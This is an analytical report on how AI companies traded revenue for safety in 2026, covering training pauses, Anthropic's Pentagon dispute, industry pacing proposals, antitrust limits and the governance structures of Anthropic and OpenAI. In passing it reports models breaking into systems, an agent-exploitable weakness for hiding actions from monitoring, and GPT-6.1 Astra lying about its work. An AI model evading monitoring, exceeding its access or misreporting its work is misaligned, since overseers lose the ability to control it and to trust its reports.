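The highest figure is about 0.15% of the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI sought in December, so cutting the chance of ruin by 0.15 percentage points would have repaid its shareholders. The estimate leaves out computing power wasted during the pauses and customers who left for good. It also leaves out the work spent on GPT-6.1 Astra, although OpenAI hopes to build later models on the same base.

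### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic lost business more directly in its dispute with the Pentagon. It had a $200 million contract and was the first frontier developer to put models on classified government networks, according to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Citing Anthropic's court filing, The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company agreed to drop all but two of its restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human control.

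In February, President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, ordered its staff to remove Claude within 180 days, and barred contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 26 March | A federal judge in California blocked one designation for the time being, finding that it looked like retaliation for Anthropic's views |
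| 8 April | The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. declined to suspend the other |
| 27 August | The California court struck down the first designation |
| 25 September | The appeals court upheld the second by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asked the appeals court to rehear the case |
| 18 November | The government urged the court to refuse |

The September ruling could make safety restrictions more expensive for other companies too. The law covers the risk that someone could "manipulate" how a product works, and the majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counts, whatever Anthropic's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the judges as having no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions". Anthropic argued in its request for a rehearing that this reading could apply to every government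 contractor. The government says it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms, not because of the company's views on safety.

The $200 million contract is about 0.3% of a year's revenue at Anthropic's third-quarter pace. The larger danger is that other customers leave. Executives said the designation could cost billions of dollars in lost business and reputational damage, according to Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026). Nolan reports that Anthropic warned in its prospectus that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts, and that its reputation could suffer however the case ends. A loss of $2 billion a year would be about 3% of revenue, which is painful but affordable for a company growing this fast.

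Anthropic restricted how Claude could be used but went on training it and selling it to other customers. The two limits would apply however safe or capable the model became. The dispute therefore shows that the company will give up some revenue for a principle. It is weaker evidence of whether Anthropic would also fall behind its rivals for a principle, because losing a customer doesn't delay the next model.

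### Proposals to slow down together

By August, people at several leading companies were calling for the industry to slow down together. Some of Anthropic's leaders and many of its employees signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter in favor of more coordination on the speed of AI development. Anthropic distinguishes between two kinds of pacing. In the first, a company chooses safety over speed in its own decisions. In the second, the whole field sets up a process that stops companies from racing one another. Anthropic said it wanted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for the second kind as soon as possible.

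Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing should mean companies taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to, rather than delaying for a fixed period.

In his 12 September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei proposed independent evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same.

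Companies can't check each other's safeguards, and these embedded evaluators could help with that. In a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found several new weaknesses, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of them to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its products, but the reviewers hadn't verified this. An evaluator who stays inside the company could check such fixes, if the company grants access and lets the evaluator publish bad news.

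Anthropic's October prospectus kept the same division. As thezvi reads it, the company will admit embedded evaluators on its own but will do the rest only if the whole industry does. Five weeks later, Anthropic went further by adopting the 14-day wait and pausing the general release of new advanced models.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a joint standards body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to set up by early 2027. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI has also argued for international standards, which it says could establish what counts as good evidence of safety and stop countries and companies from losing out by being careful when others aren't.

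### The antitrust obstacle

An agreement between rivals to slow down could be illegal. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and competitors who agree to delay their products deprive customers of better or cheaper ones. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per unit of text than GPT-6 Astra did. If OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to release nothing new until 2027, businesses would have kept paying the old price.

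A good motive doesn't make it legal for competitors to agree to slow down. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. Regulators also have reason to distrust companies that agree to go slowly. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled.

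Supporters of joint pacing have several replies:

- A company may slow down by itself, because the law covers agreements and not independent decisions. But a judge might infer an agreement if two rivals publicly promised to slow down only if the other did.
- Companies can agree on what evidence of safety a model needs, without agreeing on release dates. Courts usually weigh the benefits of a common standard against its harm to competition.
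- Companies may lobby together for a law that slows all of them.
- The Justice Department can tell companies in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan, and Congress can exempt an agreement from antitrust law.

Companies that write shared standards can use them to shut out competitors. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring had packed a meeting of the association that drafts American fire codes to vote down plastic pipes. The Supreme Court held that they could be sued even though the rule was officially about safety. A standards body controlled by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would raise the same suspicion, especially if open-weight models could not meet its standards.

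Antitrust law is therefore a serious obstacle to an agreement on release dates and a much smaller one to embedded evaluators or common tests. Antitrust law doesn't explain why a company won't slow down alone. Government involvement would remove much of the legal danger, which may be one reason Anthropic says that joint pacing needs coordination between government and industry.

### Will companies pay for safety before something goes wrong?

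One could read these cases as evidence that AI companies will give up money for safety. OpenAI stopped training twice, cancelled a flagship model and accepted a permanent increase in its computing costs, all without a government order. Toner called the August pause a positive sign and a possible guide for the future.

The other reading is that companies act after visible harm, when the pause is short and their rivals have similar problems. The training pauses fit this reading well, since all three followed security incidents and the two broadest lasted 11 days and two weeks. OpenAI and Anthropic had both just had to explain break-ins by their own models, so neither could easily win customers by pointing to the other's failures. But not every competitor slowed down. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI's pause with Meta's approach.

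OpenAI also had reasons to pause other than public safety. Several of its senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman, who runs the non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have gone without a pause. The company was preparing to list its shares, and another break-in could have frightened investors. GPT-6.1 Astra's faults, such as lying about its work, would have annoyed paying customers. Cancelling the model shows that OpenAI will delay an unreliable product, as many companies would.

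Anthropic's restriction of Mythos and its dispute with the Pentagon don't fit the second reading. In both cases it acted before a public accident, and it kept its two limits on military use even though the government punished it for them. But Anthropic could sell Mythos to selected customers in the meantime, and the Pentagon contract was a small part of its business. These cases are therefore good evidence that a company will accept a modest loss for safety without being forced to, but poor evidence that it would accept a lasting loss of its position in the market.

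Anthropic's pause in general releases, announced on 30 November, is a harder test. OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra 13 days earlier, at a lower price than its predecessor, and Anthropic had been a public company for less than two weeks. If Anthropic holds back a finished model for months while its customers move to OpenAI, it will have done something no AI company did earlier in 2026.

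## Can corporate structure protect safety commitments from investors?

Investors who dislike Anthropic's pause in releasing new models can sell their shares, but they can't vote to end it. The company's seven co-founders hold just over half of the votes, and a separate trust chooses most of the board. On the day the shares began trading, Stokel-Walker (2026) asked in *As Anthropic Goes Public* who can say no when commercial pressure conflicts with the company's promise to develop AI responsibly. The answer depends on corporate law and on who holds which shares.

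### What a public benefit corporation must do

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can delay a product for safety, because courts rarely overrule a business decision that could plausibly pay off in the long run. They take a bigger legal risk if they openly put the public ahead of shareholders. In *eBay v. Newmark* (2010), the founders of the classified-ads site Craigslist adopted a defence against eBay, a minority shareholder, to protect the site's community-minded culture. A Delaware court struck down the defence because a for-profit company has to seek value for its shareholders.

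A public benefit corporation largely removes that risk, because its directors must balance the public's interests against shareholders'. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Directors meet the duty if they are informed, have no conflict of interest, and make a decision that a person of sound judgement could approve.

Anthropic's board could therefore delay a dangerous model at a cost of billions of dollars. It could also release the model, arguing that patients need the cures it might help discover. The company's purpose allows either decision, as did the original 2021 wording, "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026).

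Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Together they must own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth $2 million if that is less. At Anthropic's offer price, 2% would have cost about $30 billion, so the lower threshold of $2 million applies, or about 24,000 shares. A hospital harmed by one of Anthropic's models could sue for its own losses, but it couldn't sue the directors for neglecting the public.

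Shareholders could use this right to demand either more profit or more caution, but they would probably lose either way because the test is so lenient. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its public purpose could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities, even if that hurt them in the near term.

A company can also give up its public benefit status. xAI was a Nevada public benefit corporation until it gave up the status in 2024. Delaware made dropping the status easier in 2020 by lowering the required shareholder vote from two-thirds to a simple majority.

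### Who controls Anthropic

Anthropic has five classes of shares, and three of them carry votes but no claim on its profits.

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other insiders | Ordinary matters, with at most 49.9% of the votes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | Ordinary matters, with 50.1% of the votes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of the directors |
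| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |

Any four of the seven co-founders decide how the Class F share votes, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*. If no four agree, its votes split in the same proportion as those of the Class A shares. A co-founder keeps a say over the Class F vote even after giving away 98% of their own shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*).

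Reports differ on when the founders' control ends. Lichtenberg writes that the Class F share disappears once the number of remaining founders has been below three for 90 days, while the Los Angeles Times reports that their control ends about three years after the number falls below three. The trust's power has no expiry date, so it should matter more once the founders have gone.

The trust has five seats, one of them empty in October 2026. Its trustees serve one-year terms and choose their own successors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company designed the trust so that trustees would have no financial interest in Anthropic. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that, under the prospectus, they have no authority over strategy or daily management. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026)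 reports that the trust can stop company decisions, mainly by choosing directors who will do so.

Even the trust's power to choose a majority of the board has not always given its directors a majority. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes the board in early October, when four of its seven seats were reserved for directors chosen by the trust. One of the four was vacant, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive broke ties, so Dario Amodei could have settled a dispute between the two groups.

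### Who can overrule the trust

*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the trust's lawyers, described a failsafe that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the trust without the trustees' consent. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* objected that investors could therefore abolish the body that was supposed to resist them. The objection was reasonable, though a trust that nobody could correct would also have had dangers.

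As thezvi reads the prospectus, the listing moved this power to the founders, who can now overrule the trust if the employees agree. Employees vote through their Class E shares, which they hold almost entirely in proportion to the ordinary shares they have pledged to charity. The people the trust is meant to supervise can remove it, while public investors no longer seem able to.

Outsiders can't fully check these arrangements, because the agreement that governs the trust isn't public. According to loops, the charter in force before the listing had no clause that let shareholders override the trust, so any power to do so had to be in the unpublished agreement.

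### A delay that shareholders oppose

Suppose Anthropic finishes a model that might help people make biological weapons. Its safety staff want another three months to improve the safeguards. The delay would cost $6.8 billion in revenue, according to the middle estimate given earlier. Every Class A shareholder except the founders wants the model released now.

If Amodei favours the delay and the board supports him, the shareholders can't stop it. Each founder has about 1.6% of the votes through personal holdings, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Those holdings and the Class F share together give the seven founders about 61% of the votes, enough to defeat a resolution demanding the release even if every other shareholder voted for it.

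If the founders couldn't agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes would instead follow the Class A split, and the resolution would pass with about 78% even if all seven founders voted their own shares against it. But Delaware law leaves running a company to its board, so the resolution would normally be only advisory. A shareholder could also sue, but would have to show that no sensible board would accept the delay.

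If Amodei wanted to release the model and the trustees wanted to wait, the trustees couldn't order a delay, but the directors they chose could vote for one or replace Amodei as chief executive. If those directors refused, the trustees could remove them and appoint others. The model might be released before they finished, although in 2023 the trust had a right to advance notice of some major board decisions.

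If the trustees tried to bring the founders back into line, the founders could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. The Los Angeles Times calls the outcome of such a dispute one of the murkier parts of the structure.

| Who | Could they force the delay? | Could they block it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | Yes, unless the board overrules him | Yes, unless the board overrules him |
| Majority of the board | Yes | Yes |
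| The trust | Only by changing directors | Only by changing directors |
| Four founders | Only through the directors they elect, a minority | The same, or by overruling the trust with employees' help |
| Public shareholders | No | No |
| People the model might harm | No | No |

The table covers only formal powers. If shareholders sold, the share price would fall, making it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and reducing the value of employees' shares. Amazon and Google have no ordinary votes, but Anthropic depends on their computing power. The share structure also doesn't protect the company from pressure from customers, lenders or rivals.

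### How OpenAI's structure failed its first test

OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015 and created a for-profit arm in 2019 to raise money. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, whose board controlled the whole organisation. Time's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* explains that the board had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. On paper, this was stronger protection from investors than Anthropic has now.

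OpenAI's board used its power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the main investor, offered them jobs. Within five days Altman was back as chief executive, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board.

The board lost without any investor outvoting it, because the employees owned shares whose value depended on the company surviving, and Microsoft could supply them with computers and salaries. Directors can therefore use a legal power and still lose if the staff and the main supplier of computing side with the chief executive. It's uncertain whether staff would also revolt over the delay of a dangerous model, since the dismissal wasn't clearly about safety.

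Anthropic's general counsel told worried investors that what happened at OpenAI couldn't happen at Anthropic. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a company spokesperson gave as one reason that the trust had no power to dismiss the chief executive. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, thought a repeat was possible. She has the better argument now that the trust can choose most of the board, because a board can dismiss a chief executive.

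### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the cap on investors' returns. The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new company and Microsoft about 27%. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors.

OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to oppose the change, because they supervise charities' assets. They obtained several conditions:

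- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, up to halting a release.
- The committee's chair sits on the foundation's board and may observe the company's board meetings, but can't be one of the company's directors.
- OpenAI must tell the attorneys general in advance about major changes to its governance.

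OpenAI's arrangement has advantages over Anthropic's. If a model needed a three-month delay, OpenAI's committee could order one itself, whereas Anthropic's trustees would have to work through directors. The committee wouldn't count shareholders' losses in its decision, while Anthropic's board may weigh them. A public official could also step in if OpenAI broke the conditions.

OpenAI's weakness is that the same people have filled most seats on the foundation's and the company's boards. The conditions required only two of the foundation's directors, including the committee's chair, to stay off the company's board. The agreement may also change. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) said he wouldn't be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify it should the structure hurt the company's valuation in a share sale.

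### Founders without a trust

At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO*. He can elect every director, so he could impose or refuse a three-month delay regardless of what other shareholders wanted. SpaceX's listing similarly concentrated power in Elon Musk, whereas Anthropic needs four of its founders to agree, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*.

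Such control is common in technology. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 technology companies that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares. Their founders usually defend this control as a way to plan for the long term, but long-term planning doesn't require any commitment to safety.

### What the safeguards have done so far

Neither Anthropic's trust nor OpenAI's safety committee has visibly stopped anything. Before version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the board had to approve changes to the policy in consultation with the trust. The trustees didn't publicly object when version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause. The directors they had appointed weren't yet a majority of the board when that version took effect in February 2026. Ewan Kingston, a business ethics professor, says they became a majority with an appointment on 14 April.

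The trust has since gained some duties under the policy, such as approving risk reports that rely heavily on rivals' behaviour. But thezvi describes it as a good governance body, not an AI safety body. In October, its four trustees were the head of a health charity, a national security expert, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. They may be good judges of a chief executive's honesty but less able to tell whether a model's tests were adequate.

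Altman described OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra as a normal business decision, so the cancellation isn't evidence that the safety committee used its power to halt a release. In November 2025 the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press whether it had ever stopped or changed a release, because its discussions are confidential. That power may influence managers even when the committee issues no order, but outsiders can't tell whether it does.

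### Do these structures protect safety or managers?

Critics argue that these structures free managers from investors without obliging them to be careful. The Los Angeles Times calls the Anthropic founders' control "impregnable" and notes that shareholders could do nothing if management failed. Investors also sometimes want more caution than managers do. The Straits Times reports that Meta agreed in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion over children's safety, after resisting shareholders who had tried for years to raise the issue at its annual meetings.

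The case for limiting investors' control is that a company will accept a large loss for safety only if someone is free to refuse its investors, who bear little of the harm from a catastrophe. Anthropic's founders have also pledged to give away 80% of their shares, which weakens their personal reason to hurry. But at the offer price, each founder's stake was worth about $20 billion, and the fifth they would keep is still about $4 billion. They may also want the share price to rise for the sake of the charities that will receive the rest.

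The reply works as long as the founders remain cautious. If they stop, Anthropic's trust is the main formal check on them, and they can overrule it with the support of employees whose wealth depends on the company. Those employees might refuse, just as OpenAI's staff objected to Greg Brockman's political donations. But in 2023 OpenAI's staff sided with their chief executive against the board. Anthropic could strengthen the check by publishing the trust agreement and giving the trustees the power to halt a release themselves, as OpenAI's committee can.
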